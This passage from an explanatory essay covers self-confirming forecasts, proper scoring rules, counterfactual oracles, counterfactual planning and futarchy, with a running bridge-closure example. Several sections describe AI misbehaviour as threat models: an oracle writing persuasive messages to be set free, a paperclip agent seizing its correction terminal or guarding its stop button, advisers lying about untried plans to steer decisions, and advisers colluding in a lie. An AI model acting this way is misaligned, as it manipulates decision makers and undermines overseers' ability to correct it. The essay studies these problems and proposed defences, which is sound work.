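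The circularity limits what the proposals about the actor can achieve. Leong wanted the adviser to forget specific information that doesn't affect the outcome. But to know whether the engineers' report affects the bridge, the adviser has to know whether the bridge would have been different if the engineers had written something else.

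## When the answer changes what people do

An adviser's answer can change the town it describes. Suppose the council plans to run a free ferry during the closure, asks the adviser what share of drivers will use it, and publishes the forecast. If the forecast is below 50%, the ferry company sends one small boat, the queues put people off, and 10% of drivers use it. If the forecast is 50% or more, the company sends a full fleet and 90% use it.

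In another town, drivers can get round the closed bridge on a narrow back road. If the published forecast is that fewer than half will take the back road, people expect it to be clear and 90% take it. If the forecast is half or more, they expect a jam and only 10% do.

| Published forecast | Drivers who use the ferry | Drivers who take the back road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below 50% | 10% | 90% |
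| 50% or more | 90% | 10% |

A forecast is self-confirming if publishing it leads to the outcome it describes. For the ferry, 10% and 90% are both self-confirming, while 30% and 60% are wrong. For the back road, no published forecast is right, even if the adviser knows everything about the second town, because a low forecast sends drivers onto the road and a high one keeps them off it.

Economists argued about this long before AI. According to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025), Oskar Morgenstern concluded in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because public forecasts can defeat themselves. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and also Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used theorems from topology to prove that forecasts can influence events and still be right. Such theorems require people's reactions to change without sudden jumps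 as the forecast changes. For example, if use of the back road fell steadily from 90% at a forecast of zero to 10% at a forecast of 100%, a forecast of 50% would come true.

Perdomo shows that a forecaster can pass many tests of accuracy even when reactions jump, by choosing its forecasts partly at random. Suppose the adviser tosses a coin each time and publishes either 49% or 51% for the back road. Publishing 49% leads to 90%, and publishing 51% leads to 10%, so the average forecast and the average outcome are both 50%. If the two forecasts are close enough, the adviser will pass any test that treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. But each forecast misses by about 40 points, so the forecasts are useless to a council deciding how many police officers to send to the back road.

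### Why accuracy can't choose

Researchers call a forecast performative if it changes what it forecasts. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the field aims to build models that do well on the data they bring about.

When a model has gone wrong, developers usually retrain it on recent results. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens if they keep doing this. For the ferry, an adviser that first forecasts 30% sees a take-up of 10%, changes its forecast to 10%, and stays there. If it first forecasts 60%, it ends at 90%. For the back road, its forecast switches between 90% and 10% forever. The paper proves that retraining settles down if the measure of error has a suitable shape and people react weakly enough to changes in the model. With the steady reaction on the back road, the forecasts go from 30% to 66%, 37% and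 60%, and close in on 50%.

Retraining therefore moves the ferry adviser to whichever self-confirming forecast is on the same side of 50% as its starting forecast, whether or not that one is better for the town. Both self-confirming forecasts are exactly right, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, but only one keeps most cars off the neighbouring crossing.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this one produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. *From Fairness to Infinity* (2024) points out that optimality is counterfactual, because it concerns the data that would have resulted from other forecasts. A stable model can be far from optimal. Perdomo describes an event whose probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point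 below any higher forecast. A forecaster that alternates at random between 50% and a slightly higher number passes the tests, but its average squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this case. A forecast of 0% has an error of 0.01. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) also finds that methods that search for stable models can end at the model with the greatest error.

Optimal forecasts have a problem of their own, because one way to reduce error is to make the world easier to predict. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast p and decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

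f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

This makes 10%, 60% and 90% self-confirming. Suppose the newspaper penalises the AI by the square of its error, which is (1 − p)² if there is a run and p² if there isn't. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster with no influence over events does best on average by reporting what it believes. But this forecaster does have influence:

| Forecast of a run | Chance of a run after the forecast | Average penalty |
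| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The rule gives the same expected score to the honest forecast that probably saves the bank and the honest forecast that probably ruins it. It gives the highest expected score to a dishonest forecast that a run is certain, because announcing this makes a run so likely that the AI loses almost no points for exaggerating slightly.

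Every strictly proper scoring rule shares this fault with squared error. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that each one sometimes rewards a forecast that isn't self-confirming, even when exactly one self-confirming forecast exists. Under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-confirming unless it gives one outcome a probability of 100%. For yes-or-no questions, a scoring rule can be designed to bring the best-scoring forecast as close to self-confirming as desired, if the designer knows a limit on how strongly people react. Such a rule has to reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, and it still favours either the highest or the lowest of the self-confirming forecasts. With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) removes the incentive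 to manipulate in a model that adds audits of the forecaster.

Oesterheld and colleagues also suggest training the AI to match the outcome while treating that outcome as fixed, then repeating the process. This gives the AI no reason to steer events towards a forecast that scores well, but its starting point may again determine which forecast it settles on. In the ferry case, the AI would do better to tell the council privately that either forecast would come true if announced, because choosing between them means deciding how many boats the town will have, which is the council's decision.

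### An answer that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, whose four readings of a judge's instruction came up earlier, has proposed a way to take the influence out of the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, consider an oracle, an AI that can do nothing except answer questions. They assume the worst about it, namely that it is clever enough to write something that would persuade its readers to set it free. Their "counterfactual oracle" works as follows:

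1. Someone asks about a measurable quantity F, such as the ferry's take-up, and the oracle writes an answer.
2. With a small probability, a random "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for its accuracy.
3. In all other cases, the system switches the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

If E is the event that an erasure happens, the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F given E. The answer can't affect this value, because nobody reads the answer when E happens. The oracle also gains nothing by writing a persuasive message, because its reward is zero whenever someone reads the message. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows this in a diagram with two copies of the world, where the state of the actual world has no influence on the oracle's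 reward.

The design also leaves just one right answer. Suppose 35% of drivers use the ferry if no forecast appears. The oracle then forecasts 35% and can't choose between 10% and 90%. But if the council publishes the 35%, take-up falls to 10%. The published forecast is wrong because it only predicts what drivers do when they haven't seen a forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this effect in an experiment with 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the oracle's forecast, each company makes a fixed profit. If investors and customers do see it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network only on cases where nobody saw the forecast, and its error fell to zero in those cases but not in the ones where the forecast was published. For a company that would have made 6, the network learns to forecast 6, and if that forecast is published, the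 company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The self-confirming forecast would have been 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Even a perfect counterfactual oracle is therefore wrong about every profitable company whose forecast is published.

For some questions, the oracle should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. When people ask about dangers, they hope to prevent what the oracle predicts. If it predicts that the other crossing would jam for weeks without a warning, the council can use that prediction to prevent the jam. The oracle is less suited to a question like "how well will this plan go once we have read your advice?"

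The council can partly solve this problem by including an announcement in the question. It could ask what take-up would be if it announced a forecast of 90%, with the oracle's own answer still subject to erasure. The right answer to that question is 90%. If the announced forecast were 35%, the right answer would be 10%. After a few such questions, the council would know how the town reacts to forecasts and could choose which one to announce.

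However, the council would have to make those announcements in the erased cases too. Armstrong and O'Rourke stress that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer is erased. Similarly, a council that asks about closing its bridge has to be willing to close it when the answer is erased, even though that answer might have been that the other bridge would collapse under the traffic. If the council isn't willing, somebody has to find another way to reward accuracy about plans that nobody tries. Learning from erasures is also slow. If they happen 1% of the time, the council has to ask 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers.

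People also must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. The four towns on one river would therefore need to have their answers erased together. Otherwise, a council whose answer was erased could still hear the same forecast from a neighbour and act on it.

In another design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, people can read every answer, but the oracle can choose only from a short list, such as yes and no. This limits its ability to manipulate them. Its answer can still be self-confirming, since either "below 50%" or "50% or more" would come true for the ferry if the oracle gave it. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against questions where naming an outcome can turn it from unlikely to likely.

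### Asking as if the answer had no influence

A question can also include the assumption that nobody will read the answer, so that nobody actually has to erase it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose this for a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world instead of pursuing goals in it. One part would produce theories to explain its data, and another would calculate the probability of an answer given a question and its assumptions. They recognise that even a system that only predicts could, in effect, choose among several self-fulfilling answers, so the asker would tell it to assume that its output has no effect on the world, for instance because someone deletes it immediately.

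A separate instance of the AI then assesses what would happen if people saw the answer, including whether it could cause harm or break ethical rules. This second instance helps determine whether to release the answer but doesn't change it. The system could, for example, hold back a forecast that would sway an election.

For the ferry, the first instance would predict 35% take-up, and the second could predict that publishing this number would cut take-up to 10%. Together, the two predictions supply the information that the counterfactual oracle leaves out. But if the council reads the second prediction, it may order more boats, which would make that prediction wrong too. The second prediction has much less influence if the system uses it only to decide whether to release the first, but withholding an answer can still affect what people do. For example, a council that asks whether its bridge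 will survive the winter and gets no reply may well close the bridge.

Bengio and colleagues warn that the supposed scenario must not contradict the AI's training data. If it does, the conditional probability is again an undefined 0/0, and any answer satisfies the training objective, which the supposition was meant to prevent. For example, the data might include years of news reports about ferry companies that changed their timetables because of the AI's forecasts. Assuming that "the AI's output has never influenced anyone" would contradict those reports. The narrower assumption that "someone deletes tonight's answer" is safer because it wouldn't.

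A consistent scenario can still mislead if the AI treats it as evidence about what else has happened. If most of the deleted answers in its data were lost in power cuts, the deletion suggests a power cut, and the AI may predict that the ferry will be empty because the pumps at the landing stage have failed. Armstrong and O'Rourke's erasures avoid this problem because they are random and carry no information about the town. A Scientist AI could avoid the problem if the asker specified a random deletion, or if the system set the deletion from outside, as the do-operator does.

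### Planning in a deliberately false model

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes an AI with the false assumption built in. The AI learns a model of the real world and then deliberately changes that model. It works out which action would be best in the changed model, which Holtman calls the planning world, and performs that action in the real world.

In the oracle version, people in the planning world always see a blank screen, whatever the oracle writes. Its best answer is therefore its best prediction of what happens when nobody gets an answer, and every erasure happens inside the model. The oracle still has to learn how people react to a blank screen, which it never shows them. Holtman suggests using past occasions when the screen showed the answer to a different question, since that answer would have told people no more about the current question than a blank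 screen would.

The method also applies to machines that act. In one of Holtman's examples, an agent makes paperclips, and its owners can correct its goal through an input terminal. It can make 10 paperclips or use the terminal to give itself a new goal that awards 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ points for doing nothing. An agent with an accurate model chooses the new goal, and would fight its owners for the terminal even with a 1% chance of winning. In the planning world, later signals from the terminal don't affect how the agent scores its actions, so it gains nothing by seizing the terminal and makes paperclips. Similarly, pressing a stop button stops the real agent but has no effect in the planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to guard the button.

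Holtman argues that greater intelligence would not lead the machine to correct its false planning model and remove the button. The real machine carries out whatever action the planning calculation returns, and nothing in that calculation rewards it for correcting the model. Only the agent in the planning world has the goal of making paperclips, and Holtman says that expecting the real machine to remove the button confuses it with that agent.

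A more serious objection is that planning on a false assumption can do harm. Suppose software of this kind manages the bridge repair, and the fastest plan removes the old supports in June and installs new ones in July. The software plans as if the stop button does nothing, so it assumes July's work will always follow June's. This assumption gives it no reason to guard the button, but also no reason to prefer a slower plan that keeps the bridge standing at every stage. If the council presses the button on 30 June, the bridge will have no supports.

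In another of Holtman's examples, the paperclip agent doesn't care about the terminal's signal but may still take the terminal apart for scrap metal, so the owners should put the terminal far from the factory and keep cheaper metal nearby. In another, an agent that plans to threaten people may block the stop button first, because its threats work better on people who can't reach the button. In an example from Holtman (2020), *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, the simulated people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work. Holtman warns that giving those people better weapons to discourage the agent from starting a fight could make the real agent more dangerous. One plausible reason is that an agent that expects stronger attackers has more reason to arm itself.

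Designers can partly answer this objection by adding further protections. Instead of simply halting, Holtman's agent could follow a shutdown routine that engineers wrote in advance, which for the bridge might mean putting in temporary supports. This helps only if the engineers foresaw the situations that the software's plans can lead to. Designers can also make the agent plan only a few steps ahead so that it never starts long schemes, but then it also ignores damage that appears later. Holtman claims only that counterfactual planning removes some direct incentives, and recommends several independent safeguards because none of them brings the risk to zero.

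The objection is less serious for an adviser than for software that acts by itself. The adviser's plan has to go through the council before anyone starts work on the bridge, and the councillors know that the stop button works. They can ask an engineer what happens if the work stops in June.

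## Scoring answers about plans nobody carried out

Suppose the council has two plans for the bridge and money for only one. Plan X, a full repair, has an 80% chance of success. Plan Y, a cheap patch, has a 5% chance. The council doesn't know these figures, so it asks an AI to forecast each plan's chance of success, carries out the plan with the higher forecast, and scores the AI on the result. Nobody can check the forecast for the other plan, because nobody learns how that plan would have gone.

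The score is

1 − (forecast − result)²

where the result is 1 for success and 0 for failure. This is the squared penalty from the bank-run example turned into a reward. On average, honest forecasts earn:

Plan X: 0.8 × (1 − 0.2²) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.8²) = 0.84

Plan Y: 0.05 × (1 − 0.95²) + 0.95 × (1 − 0.05²) = 0.9525

The AI scores higher if the council chooses Y, because a plan that nearly always fails is easy to predict. It can steer the council toward Y by giving an honest 5% for Y and claiming that X has no chance. The council then chooses Y, the patch probably fails, and the AI's forecast for Y looks accurate. The lie about X doesn't lower its score, because nobody carries out X.

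Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that selection can produce the same behaviour even if the AI isn't scheming, for instance when systems compete for customers. If customers keep choosing the AI with the best record, they will favour one that steers people towards predictable plans.

### Why another formula doesn't help

In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that the problem extends beyond squared error. As Hudson explains, their result applies when the decision maker always takes the plan with the best forecast and the scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that swapping the labels "success" and "failure" leaves the scores unchanged. No such rule always gives the adviser a reason to be honest about the best plan and let the decision maker choose it. In their example, the adviser's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. One plan has a 50% chance of success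 and the other 25%. If the adviser is honest, the decision maker takes the first plan, and the adviser's average score is −0.69. If the adviser claims that the first plan has only a 20% chance, the decision maker takes the second, and the average score rises to −0.56.

An adviser may also lie to get a particular forecast tested. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) shows this for a decision market, where experts take turns revising a public forecast for each plan and are rewarded for the accuracy they add. For example, a company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecasts give solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths. The last expert agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only one third. If the expert reports this, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing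 because they haven't improved the wind forecast. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the expert earns 2/9 on average for the correction.

### Choosing at random

Chen and colleagues prove that a market can reliably reward honesty only if every plan has some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts are. Suppose the council is certain to reject plan Y, and two experts disagree only about Y. Both experts would expect the same score from any given forecast, so no scoring rule can make each of them prefer their own honest answer.

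A random choice isn't enough by itself, because the adviser can still gain by shifting the odds. The council also has to divide each score by the chance that it would choose that plan. Suppose it gives the plan with the higher forecast a 90% chance and the other plan 10%. The adviser's average scores are then:

| How the council chooses and scores | Honest forecasts | Claiming that X has no chance |
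| --- | --- | --- |
| Always the higher forecast, plain score | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| 90% and 10%, plain score | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 90% and 10%, score divided by the chance | 1.79 | 1.15 |

In the last row, the score for a plan with a 10% chance is multiplied by ten when the council chooses it. The average score is therefore the same as if the council had carried out both plans and added up the two scores, so the adviser can't gain by making one plan more likely. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. If every question has some chance of being marked, and the assistant divides the mark by that chance, students have no reason to neglect any question.

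*Replication Markets* (2020) describes a practical use for this scheme, in which people bet on whether the results of scientific studies would hold up if somebody repeated them. A simple rule gives every study a 5% chance of being repeated. The market multiplies the payoffs for a selected study by 20, and bets on the others pay nothing. Repeating studies suits a lottery because an unnecessary repeat wastes some money but does little other harm.

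This method works less well for the bridge, because the council must sometimes carry out the patch. With the 90% and 10% odds, its chance of success falls from 80% to 72.5%. The council could lower the 10% to one in a million, but then it would almost never test a forecast for the patch, and any score it did give would be a million times larger. Hudson notes that for a machine learning system, arbitrarily small chances require arbitrarily large amounts of training data. Decision makers also often can't commit to a sufficiently bad action, or don't know the exact odds that they would choose each plan.

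Some plans would do too much damage to carry out just to score forecasts about them. If the council wants 100 scored forecasts about demolishing a bridge and not replacing it, it has to demolish 100 bridges. Making demolition less likely only means that this takes longer. The council could announce a lottery without holding it, but the advisers' incentives depend on their believing the lottery is real, and an AI that can read the council's records would notice that the unpopular plans never win.

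### Paying for results

Instead of scoring accuracy, the council could reward the adviser when the plan goes well. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends a plan and predicts its outcome for a decision maker who always follows the recommendation. They show that any scoring rule that gives the expert no reason to mislead amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the project.

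Suppose the council offers the adviser one share at each price from 1 cent to $1, in one-cent steps, and each share pays $1 if the recommended plan succeeds. The adviser gives plan X an 80% chance of success and plan Y a 5% chance. If it recommends X, it should buy the shares that cost up to 80 cents, for an average profit of $31.60. If it recommends Y, it should stop at 5 cents, for an average profit of 10 cents. The adviser therefore recommends X, and the council can infer from its purchases that it gives X about an 80% chance. The council never has to carry out a plan it expects to fail. This doesn't contradict Othman and Sandholm, because the shares pay only for success and so aren't symmetric.

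However, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such rules can strictly reward honesty only about how good the recommended plan is on average. Suppose the council values success at 100, a long delay at 50 and a collapse at 0. A plan that is certain to cause a long delay is then worth 50, and so is one with equal chances of success and collapse. The council would want to know which of these it faces, but no such rule can reward the adviser more for telling it. The adviser also has no reason to describe the plans it doesn't recommend.

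The council must also be able to put a number on every result, which Hudson thinks is often difficult. Hudson adds that payment for results can fail if the outcome changes what decision makers want or whether they can report honestly. A highly capable AI that owned shares in the repair would profit from a good report on the bridge even if the bridge were in poor condition. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that if there are several advisers, the council shouldn't let any of them sell shares short, because they could then profit from a failure.

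Hudson's own solution keeps the accuracy score but makes advisers compete. With two advisers, each receives its own score minus the other's. The council takes the more favourable forecast for each plan, then chooses the plan that looks best. Suppose one adviser claims that X has no chance and the other honestly says 80%. The council chooses X, the liar scores 0.2 − 0.84 = −0.64 on average, and the honest adviser gains 0.64. If both tell the same lie, both score zero, and either could gain 0.64 by telling the truth. An adviser gains nothing by steering the council towards a predictable plan, because its rival can forecast that plan just as easily.

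Hudson proves that if the advisers know the true chances, the competitive score leads the council to the best plan without any randomness. In a simple simulated environment, training on this score also improved accuracy and could remove manipulative behaviour a model had already learned. The guarantee is weaker for rejected plans, because advisers have no reason to lie about them but also little reason to be careful. Advisers might also collude. Two advisers that lie together score zero, the same as if both were honest, so an adviser with an outside reason to favour Y would not have to offer its rival much to join in the lie.

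*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests scoring forecasts of a proxy, something people can observe whichever plan they choose. For the bridge, the proxy could be how both repair designs perform when an engineering firm stress-tests them on a scale model. The council could then check both forecasts and still always choose the better plan, but it would rely on the scale model behaving like the bridge. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) treats random choice, proxies and competitive scores as interchangeable ways to produce a result that the advice itself hasn't selected.

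### Do conditional markets measure effects?

Even an honest forecast may estimate the wrong probability. The economist Robin Hanson proposed futarchy, a system of government in which people vote on what they value and conditional markets determine which policies would achieve it. Traders get their money back if the policy they bet on doesn't go ahead. In June 2025 the blogger Dynomight argued in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these markets estimate P(outcome | plan), but a decision needs P(outcome | do(plan)). *Prediction Markets are Confounded* had made the same objection ten years earlier.

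One could let the market make the decision so that a council's hidden motives can't affect it. Dynomight answers this proposal with an example of two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B always lands on the same side, and there is a 59% chance that this side is heads. When the market closes, someone flips the coin whose contracts have the higher price. Those contracts pay $1 if the coin lands heads, and buyers of contracts on the other coin get their money back.

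Suppose people will learn before the market closes whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. Anyone who buys B for less than $1 can't lose money. If B always lands heads, its price rises and the contract pays $1; otherwise, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Traders should therefore pay far more for B than for A, even though B is slightly less likely to land heads. Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, set up this market and had the truth about B revealed 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, B rose to about 90%.

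Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, replies that this bias arises only when traders set a price, new information then appears, and the decision depends on that information. In Bailey's market the prices were right by the close, because everyone knew the truth by then. But Dynomight had also described a version in which the bias lasts. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out. Either is equally likely to happen first, so a price U for coin B is fair if

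½ × (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0

which gives U = 74 cents. If the market closes before anyone learns the truth, B is still trading above A, and someone flips the worse coin. Hanson agrees that both prices are badly biased and says that organisers should avoid this order of events. Before each possible decision time, they could open a new market with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait.

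In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson agrees with the other side that decisions need causal estimates and that these markets give conditional ones, but argues that the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision uses information that isn't in the prices. Hanson therefore proposes that decision makers trade in the market and announce exactly when they will decide. A council could do this only if its members were willing to reveal what they know about the piers.

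Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead, since skipping a good change usually does less harm than making a bad one. A commenter asks whether the bets would then have to depend on the rejection being random, and the original bridge figures suggest that they would. Councils wanted to close 220 of the 1,000 bridges. A 5% lottery would keep 11 of these open, 9 of them weak. This would raise the failure rate for all open bridges only from 3.0% to 3.4%, still well below the 8.4% for closed ones, but the rate among the 11 alone would be 33%. A market that paid out only on those 11 would show that closure greatly helps the bridges that councils want to close.

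*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias remains even if the market has full control and no secret comes out later. Suppose someone proposes spending half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull as a monument to prosperity. If traders believe the market would approve such a waste only in good times, they will treat approval as a sign of good times and bid up contracts that pay out after approval. The high price gets the bull approved, although everyone knows building it does harm. The traders' belief is self-confirming, like the ferry forecasts.

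The post argues that a small lottery is not enough. If the market would approve the bull 90% of the time when the economy is strong, deciding 5% of cases by a coin flip lowers this only to 88%. The post also considers bets that pay out only when the coin decides, but objects that a rich company could then buy a government contract. Suppose the coin decides 1% of cases, and officials follow the highest price in 80% of the others. The company would win the contract 79% of the time and lose its bets only 0.5% of the time, so it could profitably risk about 160 times the contract's value to keep its price high.

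That calculation doesn't divide bets by their chance of counting, as Chen and colleagues require. If bets with a 0.5% chance of counting are multiplied by 200, the company can afford to risk only about 0.8 times the contract's value. But traders would then need enough money to cover losses 200 times as large, and few have that much.

The post describes its evidence from real markets as circumstantial. Ford once ran internal markets on whether customers would like certain car features if the company tested them, and the features with low prices did even worse than their prices implied. Traders may have reasoned that Ford would only test a feature if it had some merit. But Ford later said that it never showed some of the features to customers, and that it may have cancelled those bets instead of settling them at zero, which could also explain the pattern. The bronze bull scenario is coherent,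 but nobody has shown how often real markets behave this way. A council that merely consults a market has a more ordinary problem, which is that it knows things the traders don't.

### How a language model reads the question

A language model can make the same mistake without any market. *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a pause in training the most advanced AI models. The model gave a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the United States passed such a pause before the end of 2026, and 8% if it didn't. It gave the pause itself only a 1.5% chance, and its stated reasoning was that a country so unlikely to pass one would probably do so only after a severe shock. An insurer could use the 62%, but a policymaker might mistakenly read it as evidence that a pause causes disasters.

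FutureSearch's remedy is to instruct the model to imagine advising a decision maker who will decide soon, to treat each option as a separate hypothetical, and to let other people react realistically. This describes an intervention in plain words and settles some of the choices that the do-operator leaves open. The company limits the method to cases with one decision maker who supplies the context, decides soon and can't easily reverse the decision. This excludes a council, which has several decision makers. FutureSearch judges from the model's reasoning that the method works about as well as a great human forecaster. It didn't apply the method to the pause.

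### Predicting experiments on people

Randomized experiments provide a stricter test because researchers can compare the model's forecast with a measured effect. Hewitt and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way in 2024. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reports that the model could anticipate the direction and relative strength of effects in a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, which makes it harder to attribute the result to the model having read the findings.

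In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) built an automated system that predicted the outcomes of 276 field experiments from the economics literature with 78% accuracy. In these experiments, researchers change something in people's everyday surroundings. The system was much less accurate on experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which matters to a council because controversial plans often involve these subjects.

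In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave a smaller model extra training on individual answers from past experiments. Their data cover 210 experiments, 400,491 participants and 2.9 million answers. On studies not in its training data, the model's predictions matched the spread of human answers 26% better than those of the same model without the extra training, and 13% better than GPT-4o's.

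A model can closely predict the result in each condition and still estimate the effect badly. If 50% of people agree with a statement in one condition and 55% in the other, a model that predicts 52% for both is within three points each time but predicts no effect.

These tests measure how well a model predicts the effects of an intervention. The researchers assigned conditions at random, so a participant's condition isn't evidence about that person, and the right answer is the average effect on a group. But the description of an experiment in effect tells the model why people received each condition. A council's question doesn't include that information, so a model could do well on all these tests and still answer the council as it would answer an insurer. The experiments also provide little evidence about plans whose effects depend on who carries them out, as with the Kenyan teaching contracts.

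In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (2023), Gui and Toubia describe how information missing from a prompt can distort experiments in which a language model plays the participants. They found that changing one detail of the prompt can also shift unmentioned background facts, which researchers may assume stay the same. For example, if a prompt raises the price of a coffee from $3 to $6, the model's answers may also reflect a more upscale café or a richer customer. The difference between the two sets of answers then mixes the effect of the price with the effects of these other changes.

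The same problem arises with the bridge. Suppose the council has a model play 1,000 drivers, tells half of them that the bridge is closed, and compares the two groups' answers. The simulated drivers who hear about the closure may also assume that somebody found cracks in the piers, and avoid the other old bridge as well. Assigning the two prompts at random doesn't prevent this, because the model fills in the background after it reads the prompt. The result is closer to conditioning on the closure than to the intervention the council wanted. Stating the condition of the piers in both prompts would remove this difference, but the council would have to anticipate it.

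### Tests with a known right answer

Another group of tests covers particular cases that have already happened. Suppose y = 2x + u, where u is a hidden quantity that averages zero. With no other information, the best prediction for x = 4 is y = 8. Now suppose we have seen that x was 1 and y was 5. Then u must have been 3, so if x had been 4, y would have been 11. To get 11, a model has to go through Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction.

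*Executable Counterfactuals* (2025) builds its questions from computer code so that a model can't skip any of these steps. It argues that earlier tests of "counterfactual" reasoning often left out abduction, so they tested intervention instead. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) uses artificial data for the same kind of task.

The older tests may still be useful to a council that hasn't voted, since its question is also about an intervention. Neither kind of test shows whether a model would infer cracks from a closure, because both give the model the value to change and a rule for what depends on it.

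In these tests, the designers can score an answer about something that never happened because they wrote the rule and can rerun it with a different input. Nobody can do that for the bridge, so a model could pass every test and still be wrong about what repairs do to the piers.

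## Does safe advice need a theory of counterfactuals?

If a model can pass every available test and still be wrong about an untried plan, a council might want another reason to trust it, such as knowing that its method is sound. Soares and Fallenstein argue for something like this in MIRI's research agenda. They write about AI systems that act, but the argument carries over to an adviser:

1. To judge a plan, the adviser has to suppose that people carry it out, which they may never do.
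2. An adviser with a faulty method of supposing can still be very capable.
3. It would then make the same kind of mistake again and again, and people would find the mistakes hard to notice.
4. So people should understand the method before they rely on the adviser.

According to the agenda, unsatisfactory methods of counterfactual reasoning, including Pearl's, "seem powerful enough to support smarter-than-human intelligent systems". Systems that use them could still "systematically act in undesirable ways", even if their goals are good.

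An example from Soares and Fallenstein shows how a skilled AI might still use a faulty method of making decisions. An AI has made a fortune trading shares. A researcher who can predict it perfectly writes a computer virus that will cost the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million within a day. The researcher dislikes risk, and will release the virus only when quite sure that the AI will pay. An AI that considers only the effects of its action pays once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but wouldn't release it against an AI that would refuse to pay. The AI's trading skill doesn't protect it, and makes it a richer target. Causal decision theorists can answer that paying is right once the virus is out, but if either method is wrong, a very successful trader could be using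 it.

The agenda also explains why testing isn't enough. Bird and Layzell described a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by variation and selection, which was given the task of making an oscillator. It turned the tracks on its circuit board into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found this solution on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein therefore want a precise account of the problem a system is meant to solve and a reason to expect that system to solve it.

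Their model for such an account is computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess because, unlike the steps of a calculation, a player's moves don't follow necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. No computer can do this, but the description makes clear what practical chess programs approximate, whereas nobody has an equivalent description of a good decision.

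### People advise well without a theory

Hardly anyone disputes that judging a plan requires supposing that it is carried out, but people routinely do this without a theory of how. An engineer who tells a council that a repair would stop the cracking probably hasn't read Lewis's or Pearl's theories of counterfactuals. A language model learns from human writing, including a great deal of good advice, so it may learn to reason about such suppositions as people do, without anyone defining the method.

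*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) reviews the debate about MIRI's research and collects its defenders' replies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, compares making advanced AI safe without this kind of understanding to building a Moon rocket without calculus. Masons did build bridges that stood for centuries without calculus, but they learned from bridges that fell and mostly repeated designs that had stood. The engineer's advice about cracks is reliable for similar reasons. People will also ask an AI about plans with no precedent, such as banning cars starting next Monday, and human writing offers less help with those. Human writing also mixes forecasts with advice, so a model that learns from it will learn the insurer's way of reading a question as well as the council's.

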